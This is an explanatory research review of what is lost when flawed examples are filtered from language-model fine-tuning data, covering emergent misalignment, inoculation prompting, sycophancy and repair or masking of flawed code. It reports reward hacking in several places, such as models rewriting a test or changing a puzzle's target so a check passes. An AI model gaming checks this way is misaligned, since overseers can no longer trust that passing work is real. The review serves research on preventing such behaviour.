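# What Is Lost When Examples of Unwanted Behaviour Are Filtered Out of Fine-Tuning Data

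## How filtering works and how its cost is measured

Data filtering means deleting training examples that show something a developer does not want a language model to learn. Developers remove toxic or dangerous text from the huge web corpora used in pretraining, and bad examples from the much smaller sets of prompts and answers later used for fine-tuning. Researchers know more about what is lost when pretraining text is filtered. A fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand examples, so each deletion removes a larger share of the data.

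Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a pretrained model on written demonstrations. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the answer becomes more probable given the prompt. A common version counts only the answer's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes):

loss = − Σ log p(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

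For instance, Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 13,698 pairs, half of them bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. One pass through the set took 857 updates of about 16 pairs each. The loss counts every token of the answer as correct, so training on an answer that contains a good explanation and a bad habit makes both more likely.

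### Why developers delete examples

Models learn traits, or behavioural tendencies, from their training data along with skills. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in capitalised Spanish, keeping them correct. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated chat prompts in capitalised Spanish.

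More harmful traits can arise the same way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with SFT, and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning (training on rewards instead of written answers). The team does not extend the claim to other model families. If a bad property comes from SFT data, deleting the examples that show it is a natural thing to try, but Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that such filters often work surprisingly poorly.

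Developers also have reason to worry about examples that look only narrowly bad. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broad harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests answered with vulnerable code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using wrong advice in eight domains, from health to car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

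They propose that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, some of them nasty, and that training on bad car advice makes a nasty character more active. This would make the bad advice more probable, along with the rest of the character's behaviour. In support, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

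Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. They held the set at 6,000 examples and varied the contamination, meaning the share of training examples with the trait. Mild misalignment appeared at 75% for insecure code and at 25% for subtly wrong health advice. The "toxic persona" feature was already more active at 5%, when scores on the behavioural tests were still zero. They caution that these figures are not lower bounds, since other work has poisoned models with much smaller fractions. A developer who finds a few hundred bad examples among several thousand therefore has some reason to remove them.

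What filtering loses should be judged against the alternatives, which include rewriting the bad answers and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during training, then drops the instruction in use. When Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish" to training examples with answers in Spanish and in capitals, the resulting model answered in English and still often used capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviours. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. Although the method discards no examples, it has drawbacks. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction partly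 impaired the learning of capitals.

### Detectors, scores and thresholds

A filter consists of a detector, which scores every example for the trait, and a threshold. Examples that score above the threshold are flagged, and the filter deletes all of them, including any that don't show the trait.

The detector can be another language model that checks each example against a written rubric. It can be a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations. It can also use gradients, comparing the change an example would make to the weights with the change associated with the bad behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) puts the cost of ranking 378,341 preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to one prompt) at about $30 with a probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language-model judge.

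None of these is necessarily very accurate. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a gradient detector that separates insecure code from closely matched secure code with an AUC of up to 0.865. Even at the highest AUC, a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one only about 86.5% of the time, so any threshold will misclassify some examples.

A false positive is a clean example that the detector flags, and a false negative is an example with the trait that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really have the trait. Recall is the share of examples with the trait that the detector flags. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 examples in a set of 1,000 have the trait, and that a developer tries two thresholds:

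| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged examples | 120 | 250 |
| Flagged, with the trait | 80 | 95 |
| False positives | 40 | 155 |
| False negatives | 20 | 5 |
| Precision | 67% | 38% |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Contamination after filtering | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Lowering the threshold removes 15 more bad examples and 115 more clean ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how useful the clean examples were for training, which neither precision nor recall measures.

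The table also assumes that each example either has the trait or does not. However, *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that, for emergent misalignment, some examples in a bad dataset are more misaligned than others, and training on them yields a model with more of the trait. When a trait comes in degrees, someone has to set a threshold for having it before counting false positives.

### Three cases and four losses

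Suppose a user asks for a function that looks up a customer by name. The answer works and has helpful comments, but it pastes the name straight into the database query, so an attacker could type in their own commands. This is a mixed example, one that shows both a wanted skill and an unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) also uses well-documented but vulnerable code to illustrate mixed examples, and notes that when most examples are mixed, filtering leaves only a small clean subset.

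Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the n-th prime number and supplies one test, that the fifth prime is 11. Code that returns 11 for every input is a gamed solution (also called a reward hack), because it passes the automatic check without solving the task. The inoculation prompt quoted in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* is a request for this kind of code, specific to the given test and wrong on most other inputs. Gaming can also occur in tasks that don't involve code. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a student who will judge advice on a research paper by the number of relevant references, and an assistant that recommends adding many references regardless of relevance.

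The last case is an answer that agrees with the user. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks whether putting his entire savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the bad answer tells him that his instinct is right. This is sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering a user because the user wants it, not because it is warranted. But the same enthusiastic words would have been good advice if the user had proposed paying off high-interest credit card debt before investing, so a detector that responds to enthusiasm would flag both answers.

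A model can lose four things when examples like these are deleted. The first is task signal, meaning what an example teaches about doing the intended task well. The insecure look-up function, for instance, still shows how to write a look-up function. The second is clean examples that the detector flagged by mistake, such as the agreement about the credit card. The third is hard cases, if whoever wrote the answers gamed mostly the problems they could not solve honestly. The fourth is knowledge of the removed behaviour, which the model may need to recognise or refuse that behaviour. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) connects this last concern with earlier work on toxic text.

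### Splitting the loss in two

Write S(X) for the task score of a model after training on the set X. To measure what a filter costs, one needs three sets:

- C is the full set with every flagged answer replaced by a clean answer to the same prompt.
- R is a random subset of C, as large as the filtered set.
- F is the filtered set, with the flagged examples simply gone.

The loss from filtering is S(C) − S(F), and adding and subtracting S(R) splits it:

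S(C) − S(F) = [S(C) − S(R)] + [S(R) − S(F)]

The first bracket measures what is lost by having fewer examples. The second measures what is lost because of which examples were removed, since R and F are the same size but differ in what they contain.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 coding examples and the detector flags 2,000, so R and F contain 8,000 each. After training, C scores 74, R scores 72 and F scores 65. The loss is 9 points, of which 2 come from having fewer examples and 7 from which examples were removed. Adding 2,000 more examples like those the filter kept would probably not help much. If R had scored 66, the split would be 8 and 1, and adding such examples would be the obvious remedy. The second bracket can be negative, for instance if the flagged prompts were mostly near-copies of one another and taught the model little.

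An imperfect detector complicates the interpretation of the brackets because its false negatives stay in all three sets, at slightly different concentrations. Under the higher threshold in the table, the 20 missed examples make up 2.0% of C, 2.0% of R on average, and 2.3% of F. This gap is small, but it grows when the filter deletes a large part of the data and misses many unwanted examples.

Experimenters must also choose how long to train. *LoRIF* (2026) points out that at a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller set also means fewer weight updates, so any comparison with the full set mixes the effects of less data and fewer updates. Epifano instead gave every version of the data the same 857 updates, which meant slightly more than one pass through the shortened sets. Either choice is defensible, but it changes what the first bracket measures. The second bracket is unaffected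 because R and F are trained for the same length either way.

The replacement answers in C are probably the weakest point. If a better writer produces them, S(C) rises for reasons unrelated to the filter. A different writer can also change traits that nobody meant to change. Google DeepMind found that replacing the answers to small groups of prompts, around 5–10% of the set, with another model's answers removed a trait from Gemini, whereas dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. Ideally, the replacements would come from the same source as the clean examples already in the set.

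Existing studies have carried out parts of this design. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compares removing influential examples with removing random ones, but it does not repeat the remaining examples to restore the original size, and it measures the trait rather than a skill. Epifano's experiment is the closest existing test of C against F. He picked 1,712 of the 6,849 bad medical answers at random and either deleted them or had another model rewrite them as correct advice of similar length and tone. On 200 held-out medical questions, the model trained on the rewritten set scored 12.9 points higher (out of 100) than the one trained on the shortened set, with a 95% interval of 10.3 to 15.5. He did not train a model on R, a random subset of the rewritten set, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the size of the training set. Both sets also kept the other three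 quarters of the bad answers, so neither model was trained on clean data.

The choice of test used to measure S also matters. In Epifano's experiment, every model scored within one point of the original on standard multiple-choice medical benchmarks, while the judged quality of written answers varied by more than fifty points. A developer relying on the benchmarks would have concluded that neither the bad data nor the filtering had any effect.

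It is tempting to skip C and compare F with the unfiltered set, U, which the developer already has. But U differs from F in two ways at once, because it has the flagged examples' skill and also their trait:

S(U) − S(F) = [S(U) − S(C)] + [S(C) − S(F)]

The new first bracket is the trait's own effect on the score, which can be positive or negative. In Epifano's data the trait is bad medical advice, which lowers a medical score. Deletion therefore looked like a gain of 4.5 points when compared with the unfiltered set, but it left the model 12.9 points below the score it would have reached with corrected answers to the same prompts.

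Gamed solutions tend to cause the opposite error, making the loss from filtering look larger than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer scores coding models on tests the models can see, and that U gets 85, C gets 78 and F gets 76. Of the 9 points between U and F, 7 came from cheating and 2 are coding skill lost to filtering. Hidden tests would have reduced the error, since code that returns 11 for every input fails them.

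## Task skill lost when the flaw and the skill share an example

A filter keeps or deletes whole examples, but an unwanted trait often takes up only part of one. In the customer look-up function, the flaw is in the line that builds the database query. Deleting the example also removes the function's name, arguments and comments, which are all fine.

This matters more when a larger share of the examples is mixed. If 5% of a set is mixed and the rest is clean, the remaining examples probably cover most of the same ground. If 95% is mixed, the filter leaves only one example in twenty. Even a perfect detector would not prevent this loss, because every example it flags does have the trait. For example, the 6,000 Python answers that Betley and colleagues used to produce emergent misalignment are all vulnerable, so a perfect filter would remove the whole set.

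### Training on the clean 5%

Dymkiewicz and colleagues studied sets near that limit. They were mainly interested in stratified inoculation prompting, a variant of inoculation prompting, but the ordinary models they trained for comparison give an almost complete measurement of what is lost when examples are deleted.

They used six combinations of a model (7 to 70 billion parameters), a wanted skill and an unwanted trait. For each, they prepared 5,000 pairs of answers to the same requests. The mixed answer in a pair shows both the skill and the trait, and the clean answer shows only the skill. In one example, a user who is nervous about free diving asks for advice. Both answers open with a sentence on the history of the sport (the wanted skill) and tell the user not to overcomplicate things. The mixed answer then recommends diving deeper each time without much attention to safety protocols,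 while the clean one recommends gradual progress with proper breathing practice.

The unfiltered set (U) had clean answers to a random 5% of the requests and mixed answers to the rest. A perfect filter would leave about 250 clean examples (F). The full clean set (C) had clean answers to all the requests. Language-model judges scored answers to 200 new requests for skill, and the table gives their scores out of 100. Each score after fine-tuning is an average over three training runs.

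| Skill (and trait) | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered (U) | Full clean set (C) | Clean 5%, one pass (F) | Clean 5%, about 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself (sycophancy) | 1.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| French (capitals) | 1.2 | 32.0 | 67.1 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Stating its confidence (poetic style) | 5.0 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 82.4 |
| Historical context (dangerous sports advice) | 2.0 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 40.0 | 66.2 |
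| Technical terms (harmful financial advice) | 48.9 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 34.2 | 73.0 |
| Conditional guidance (dangerous medical advice) | 63.8 | 84.7 | 87.1 | 67.6 | 90.8 |

After one pass, the loss from C to F averages 22 points, ranging from 3 for French to 49 for technical terms. The loss was small for self-introductions, which came from a list of twenty phrases, and for French, where the model only had to switch to a language it already knew. Historical context has to suit each request, so 250 examples taught that skill less well. The finance model used fewer technical terms than it had before any fine-tuning.

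Filtering sometimes looked better. The filtered French model scored twice as high as the unfiltered one, although the unfiltered set contained twenty times as many French answers. The capitals evidently interfered, either with learning French or with the judge's assessment of it. The small finance set also did clearly better on 48 general questions that Betley and colleagues wrote to detect emergent misalignment. Of its model's coherent answers, 4% were harmful, against 17% for the model trained on the full clean set. About 72% of its model's answers were coherent, against 20% for the full clean set. Training on fewer examples changed the original model less, which helped here.

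The medical results show the opposite. The score for dangerous medical advice was 23 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 18 after training on the full clean set and 37 after training on only the clean 5%. So the missing examples would have reduced the trait as well as improved the skill.

These losses may be smaller than those in a real project for two reasons. First, Dymkiewicz and colleagues drew the clean 5% at random, so F is the same as R and all of the loss comes from having fewer examples. If the clean answers in a real set mostly belonged to easy requests, the loss would probably be larger. Second, the skills are habits of style or presentation that a capable model can pick up quickly. Fixing bugs or proving theorems might well need more than 250 examples.

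### Training longer on what is left

The single pass through the 250 examples also gave the models only 8 or 32 updates, depending on the setup, compared with 157 or about 625 for the full set. To separate the effect of fewer updates from that of fewer examples, Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the small set about twenty times to match the full set's number of updates.

This cut the average skill loss from 22 points to 4, so a shortage of updates accounted for about four fifths of the original loss. French and conditional guidance scored slightly higher than with the full clean set. The remaining loss was mainly in historical context (16 points) and technical terms (10 points).

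However, these scores exclude unusable answers, which consisted of unrelated word fragments or endless repetition. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that the longer training substantially degraded response quality. In the finance setup, unusable answers rose from 2 to 287 out of 600. If answers without a score count as zero, the finance model scores about 34 with either amount of training, and the apparent gain from 34 to 73 disappears. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suspect overtraining on the repeated examples.

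The other five setups did not follow this pattern. Unusable answers fell from 309 to 0 for medical advice and from 168 to 4 for poetic style, and changed by at most 18 in each of the remaining three. Across all six setups, the total fell from 527 to 340 out of 3,600 answers. One pass seems to have been too little training for some models, and twenty passes too much for one. A developer left with a small set of clean examples after filtering should probably train on it more than once, and should read the answers before trusting the score.

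### What the mixed examples would have added

Stratified inoculation prompting adds the inoculation instruction only to the mixed examples. The 250 clean examples appear about five times each, with either ordinary prompts or prompts that ask for the opposite of the trait. Researchers can then estimate how much task signal the deleted examples contained beyond what longer training on the clean ones can provide.

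Training for longer on only the clean examples still loses some task skill, though not a lot. On a scale where the original model scores 0 and a model trained on the full clean set scores 100, training on the clean 5% alone reached 56 after one pass and 91 after twenty, while stratified inoculation reached 97. Its 6-point advantage over the longer training (95% interval 3.7 to 7.9) comes almost entirely from two setups, historical context (83 against 66 in raw scores) and technical terms (80 against 73). In the other four setups, the two methods were within 3 points of each other.

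Keeping the mixed examples also left more of the trait in place than deleting them did. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured how often the trait appeared under prompts that did not ask for it, on a scale where 100 means training on mixed examples alone. Stratified inoculation scored 11.5, and longer training on clean examples scored 4.6. The second figure makes deletion look somewhat better than it was, because it leaves out more than half of the finance model's answers. Even so, a developer who cares much more about avoiding the trait than about the last few points of skill could reasonably prefer deletion.

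The method also needs clean examples that show the skill. In a variant of the French setup, nine tenths of the training answers were in capitalised French and were paired with an instruction to write in capitals. When the remaining tenth was in normal French, the model scored 69 for French under an ordinary prompt. When that tenth had neither French nor capitals, the model scored 2, the same as before fine-tuning. Apparently it had learned to use French only when the instruction was present. Clean examples of the skill are therefore particularly valuable, and a filter's false positives remove them.

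#### Missed examples and needless flags

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also simulated detector errors by swapping mixed and clean answers. With no errors, the trait scored 22.4 out of 100 under prompts that did not ask for it. They then put mixed answers among the supposedly clean examples:

| Error rate | Trait score with missed mixed examples | Trait score with needlessly flagged clean examples |
|---|---|---|
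| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

At the 5% rate, only about a dozen missed examples raised the trait score by 7 points. At the 50% rate, about 1,875 clean answers had the instruction meant for mixed ones, and the trait score fell slightly. Skill stayed between 97 and 98 on a scale where the full clean set is 100.

False positives can still do harm in a filter, because it deletes the examples it flags. Stratified inoculation keeps them, so a clean answer with the wrong instruction can still teach the skill. The damage from missed examples may also be somewhat different in a filter, since each of them appeared about five times in training, always with a prompt that did not request the trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues add that their errors were random, whereas a real detector may consistently miss subtle cases or misjudge a whole topic.

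### Clean baselines that no filter can produce

The full clean set is useful for measuring the loss, but it is easy to mistake for the result of good filtering. The same is true of a baseline that *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses in nine setups. An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights that produces the unwanted trait and serves the same purpose as an inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues attach it to the model during fine-tuning, keep it fixed, and remove it afterwards.

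Riché and colleagues compare the result with a model trained only on clean data, which they call "oracle-like". In one setup, the wanted skill is answering in French, and they have GPT-4.1 translate a set of reckless answers about extreme sports into French. For the clean baseline, GPT-4.1 writes a second set of French answers that are harmless. They use the skill score of the model trained on this second set as the maximum, and cap any higher score at that level.

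That is a sensible upper limit for a method that tries to learn a skill without a trait. But it corresponds to C, and a real filter has no clean replacements for the answers it deletes. The mixed data in these setups show both traits by design, so a perfect filter would leave very little to train on. A method could fall short of the clean baseline and still be much better than deletion. A developer who can write clean answers to all the flagged prompts doesn't need to delete those prompts.

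In one of the nine setups, models learned the task from 50,000 examples that a filter would discard entirely. The training answers were French texts in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, and using the cipher was the unwanted capability. The models never saw an ordinary French word during this training, but all three versions of the adapter method produced models that answered in French without reliably picking up the cipher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model presumably knew French beforehand, so it learned when to use French rather than the language itself.

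Methods that keep flawed data lose some skill too. Riché and colleagues report that stronger suppression of the trait often came with weaker retention of the skill. The simplest version of the adapter suppressed the trait strongly but retained less skill than inoculation prompting. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of these differences is unclear.

### Code that works but has flaws

Flawed code is the most practical case of a mixed example because developers can easily find many of the flaws with static analysis, in which software checks source code against a list of rules without running it.

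The largest of the experiments considered here found no measurable loss of correctness. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters on 4.4 million Python functions, each with a description. The static analyser Semgrep, running 686 rules, flagged 5.0% of the functions for quality problems and found syntax errors in another 0.8%. Improta and colleagues deleted both groups, fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the remaining 4.2 million functions, and compared the two:

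| | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| New functions identical to the original code | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| New functions with a quality problem | 7.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| New functions with a syntax error | 15.5% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. The one-point difference there amounts to fewer than two problems and is not statistically significant (p = 0.69). The other rows come from about 551,000 functions that each model wrote from descriptions of real code. Both fine-tuned models also scored the same on a measure of partial similarity to that code. Filtering cut quality problems by more than half, with no detectable loss of task skill on these measures.

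This is consistent with the losses in the table from Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Their filter would remove 95% of about 5,000 examples, whereas Improta and colleagues removed 6% of 4.4 million. With so many functions left, plenty of clean ones probably did much the same things as the deleted ones.

The tests could have missed a loss in particular kinds of code, though. Many of the flagged functions open files, make web requests, query databases or load stored data. HumanEval consists mostly of small self-contained puzzles, so a model could get worse at writing database code without its score falling. The 551,000 descriptions include such tasks, but a loss confined to a few percent of them would barely change the average. Matching the original code is also slightly unfair to the filtered model, because some of the originals have flaws that an exact match would have to reproduce. Scoring database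 and file-handling tasks separately, with tests that run the code, would be more informative.

The benefit was smaller for security problems. The reported totals and shares imply that these fell by about 45%, from roughly 5,000 in the unfiltered model's output to 2,800 in the filtered model's, compared with a 69% fall for problems of all kinds. Only about a fifth of the low-quality functions had a security problem, while more than half broke rules of good practice, such as specifying the text encoding when opening a file. The study also used Semgrep both to choose the deletions and to grade the results, so any flaw Semgrep cannot detect would have stayed in the training data and gone unnoticed in the output.

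Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a smaller version of the same experiment and expected filtering to reduce correctness. They used another static analyser, Bandit, to remove 6,965 of 113,811 Python functions, again about 6%. They fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on the full set and another on the filtered set. They prompted both models to write five functions of the kind that often have security flaws, including one that checks whether a user exists in a database.

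The two models received the same correctness grade on every prompt, so Xia and Alalfi found no loss. In the database task, the unfiltered model pasted the username into the query, as in the customer look-up example. As one would hope after security filtering, the filtered model used placeholders, which keep the username separate from the command.

The evidence is weak, however. Both models failed completely on three of the five prompts, so only the other two could show a loss of correctness. The filtered model's safer database query repeated the same condition many times and needed corrections before it would run. One function that the graders marked as correct loaded a file into one variable and returned a different one. Xia and Alalfi chose prompts from the areas where a filter is most likely to do damage, which makes their test more relevant than HumanEval, but five prompts and a poor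 model are not enough to establish whether filtering reduces task skill.

Both experiments removed about 6% of a large collection, and they give a developer good reason to try a security filter on similar data. They provide much less evidence about a set of a few thousand demonstrations in which most of the working code is insecure. For a set like that, the results of Dymkiewicz and colleagues are probably the better guide.

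### Repairing the flaw

If only part of an example is bad, an alternative to filtering it out is to change that part and keep the rest. In the look-up function, a programmer can replace the pasted username with a placeholder and pass the name separately. Semgrep helps by reporting the affected lines and explaining each problem.

There is decent evidence that repair retains more skill than deletion, from Epifano's medical experiment and from five setups tested by Dymkiewicz and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the clean answers in those five setups by rewriting the mixed ones, except in the sycophancy setup, where most of the pairs already existed. Training on the full repaired set beat one pass through the clean 5% by an average of 25 points across the five setups. Its advantage over twenty passes was between 4 and 5 points. A developer with a small clean remainder can therefore get much of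 the benefit of repair by making more passes over it, if the model's answers stay usable.

These repairs were easier than many real ones would be. In the French setup, GPT-5.4-mini had put the answers into capitals itself and then only had to restore normal capitalisation. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also checked each pair with language-model judges and dropped those that failed. A clean answer had to score at most 0.3 out of 1 for the trait, keep the skill, stay coherent and preserve most of the unrelated content. Someone repairing a real dataset would have to find a use for the examples that failed or delete them, and deleting them would bring back part of the original loss.

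Repaired data can also leave some of the problem in place. Fine-tuning on the full repaired set for extreme sports raised the score for dangerous advice from 16 to 27, even though every answer had passed the checks. Fine-tuning on the repaired finance set raised emergent misalignment from 3% to 17% of coherent answers. It is unclear whether traces of the bad advice survived the rewriting or the fine-tuning weakened the models' original caution in some other way. Repair also requires somebody to write a good answer, which may not be possible for problems a model gamed because it could not solve them.

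### Masking the flaw from the loss

Masking the flawed tokens avoids the need for a new answer. The tokens stay in the text but don't count towards the loss. Suppose the look-up function has 80 tokens and the vulnerable query takes up 15. Masking the query still trains the model on the other 65, which would be lost if the whole function were deleted. Fine-tuning code often supports this already, because it commonly masks the prompt.

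Masking may not work as well as repair, for two reasons. The model still reads the vulnerable query as context for the lines after it, so it learns how to continue a program that has the flaw. The example also doesn't show the model a safe query, so what it writes in that position will depend on the other examples and on what it learned before fine-tuning, which may be no better. In the experiment by Improta and colleagues, 7.1% of the functions the model wrote before any fine-tuning had quality problems, a higher share than after training on the unfiltered data. Masking would make most sense where other examples in the set show the right way to do the same thing.

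*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* applies token-level filtering to pretraining. A fairly simple way to test it directly for fine-tuning on flawed code would be to delete the functions that Semgrep flags from one copy of the data, mask only the flagged lines in another, and compare the resulting models on database and file-handling tasks. A third copy, with the flagged lines repaired, would show how much a good demonstration adds.

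Masking also works only when the flaw is confined to specific tokens, as it is with a vulnerable query. Capitals and poetic style run through the whole answer, so masking every affected token amounts to deleting it. Harmful advice is often nearly as widespread within an answer. In one of the medical examples from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, a user asks how to stop taking antidepressants. The mixed answer gives a dangerously fast schedule, plays down withdrawal and suggests a herbal substitute. With all of that masked, the model would learn little from the answer except to recommend staying hydrated.

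## Gamed solutions and the hard problems that go with them

Masking and repair are worthwhile when the rest of an example is good, but a gamed solution often has no good part to keep. For example, a function that is supposed to find prime numbers but returns 11 for every input contains nothing worth saving. Deleting gamed solutions should therefore do less harm than deleting mixed examples, and the clearest experiment so far found no sign of harm.

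### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a number game called Countdown, in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In this version, the model gets two short Python files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other with a test that checks the expression. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can game the task by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by swapping the target for a number it can reach.

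Every answer gets two scores. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A gamed solution has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. In many real programming tasks, determining the true reward would require expert judgement, but here a few lines of code compute it exactly.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher (the model that supplies the training answers). Each trace contains reasoning and the two edited files. Following common practice, they kept only the traces that earned the proxy reward, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were gamed, although nobody had asked the teacher to cheat.

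They fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on these traces, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles. The reward at this stage was the proxy reward plus some credit for correct formatting. They used the true reward only for measurement.

When Khalifa and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to game during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the puzzles. After fine-tuning on the teacher's traces, some of those six also learned to game. Gaming by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training, while their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Gaming also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval answers that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model classified 3% as gamed before training and 38% after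 it.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested higher contamination in three small models. They fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 traces and swapped honest ones for gamed ones:

| Model | Gaming after reinforcement learning, 5% contamination | 10% or 20% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

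Gaming also began later at 5% than at the higher levels. The number of gamed traces rose from 100 to 400 along with their share, so this test can't show which of the two matters. A comparison with the main experiment suggests the share does. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% gaming with nearly 190 gamed traces among 15,599, but reached about 80% with 100 among 2,000. Honest examples may offer some protection, since Qwen2.5-3B gamed about 60% of its answers after reinforcement learning alone, far more than after fine-tuning on a set that was 95% honest.

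### Why removing the gamed traces was cheap

To test filtering, Khalifa and colleagues deleted every gamed trace before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Gaming stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried.

The alternatives also reduced gaming, to below 20%, but some damaged the model's ability to solve puzzles. A strict instruction not to touch the test drove the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it near 0.4. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated gaming once its instruction was removed, but the true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered. A penalty for gamed answers during reinforcement learning did better, and the true reward kept improving.

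The conditions were unusually favourable for filtering. The filter removed only about one trace in eighty. It checked each expression against the original puzzle, so it avoided the mistakes an ordinary detector makes. A gamed trace by definition contains no correct expression, so the filter deleted no demonstrations of how to solve a puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues point out that this exact check has to run only once, on a fixed set of traces, whereas using the true reward in reinforcement learning would require running it on every new answer.

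The result doesn't quite establish that filtering lost nothing. The experiment had no set C, in which honest solutions replace the gamed ones, so nobody knows whether honest solutions to those 190 or so puzzles would have raised the true reward above 0.78. Khalifa and colleagues tested only one model this way. They also measured it after reinforcement learning on thousands of new puzzles, which may have made up for anything missing from the demonstrations, and a developer who stops after fine-tuning would not have that further training.

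### Which problems disappear

Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. If that is the usual reason for gaming, filtering out gamed solutions will also tend to filter out hard problems.

One of the published puzzles shows how this can happen. The numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried several combinations, gave up and rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had been trained only with reinforcement learning, also failed and changed the target to 175. The puzzle has a solution: 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57. If the teacher had produced a trace that gamed this puzzle, deleting it would have removed a puzzle that could have taught the model something about when to divide.

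The effect on a training set depends on how the teacher's success varies with difficulty. Suppose that a teacher attempts 10,000 problems once each, with these invented results:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest solutions | 3,920 (98%) | 3,400 (85%) | 800 (40%) |
| Gamed solutions | 40 (1%) | 400 (10%) | 900 (45%) |
| Answers that fail the automatic check | 40 (1%) | 200 (5%) | 300 (15%) |
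| Share of the set before filtering | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Share of the set after filtering | 48% | 42% | 10% |

The automatic check leaves 9,460 examples. A perfect filter then deletes the 1,340 gamed ones, or 14% of the set. The share deleted rises with difficulty, from 1% of the easy examples to 11% of the medium ones and 53% of the hard ones.

This loss is part of the bracket S(R) − S(F), which measures the effect of which examples are missing. The filtered set F has 800 hard examples out of 8,120. R, which has 8,120 examples drawn at random from the fully repaired set, would have about 1,460. Adding more examples in the filtered set's proportions would restore the total but leave hard problems at 10%. A test of mostly easy problems could well fail to detect the difference.

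In Countdown-Code the shift must have been much smaller. Even if every gamed trace came from the hardest tenth of the puzzles, the filter would have removed only about 12% of that tenth. The earlier proxy check probably changed the mix more, since it discarded around 400 traces, about twice as many as the filter for gaming. Some of those traces may have had formatting errors, but others were presumably honest failures on hard puzzles.

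### The same skew in verified answers

Developers have long used a similar filter called rejection sampling. A model writes several answers to each problem, and the developer keeps only those with the correct final answer. The discarded answers are mostly ordinary mistakes rather than gamed solutions, but both filters remove a problem from the training data when the model has no good answer to it. Research on rejection sampling is therefore the best available evidence on how much the loss of hard problems matters.

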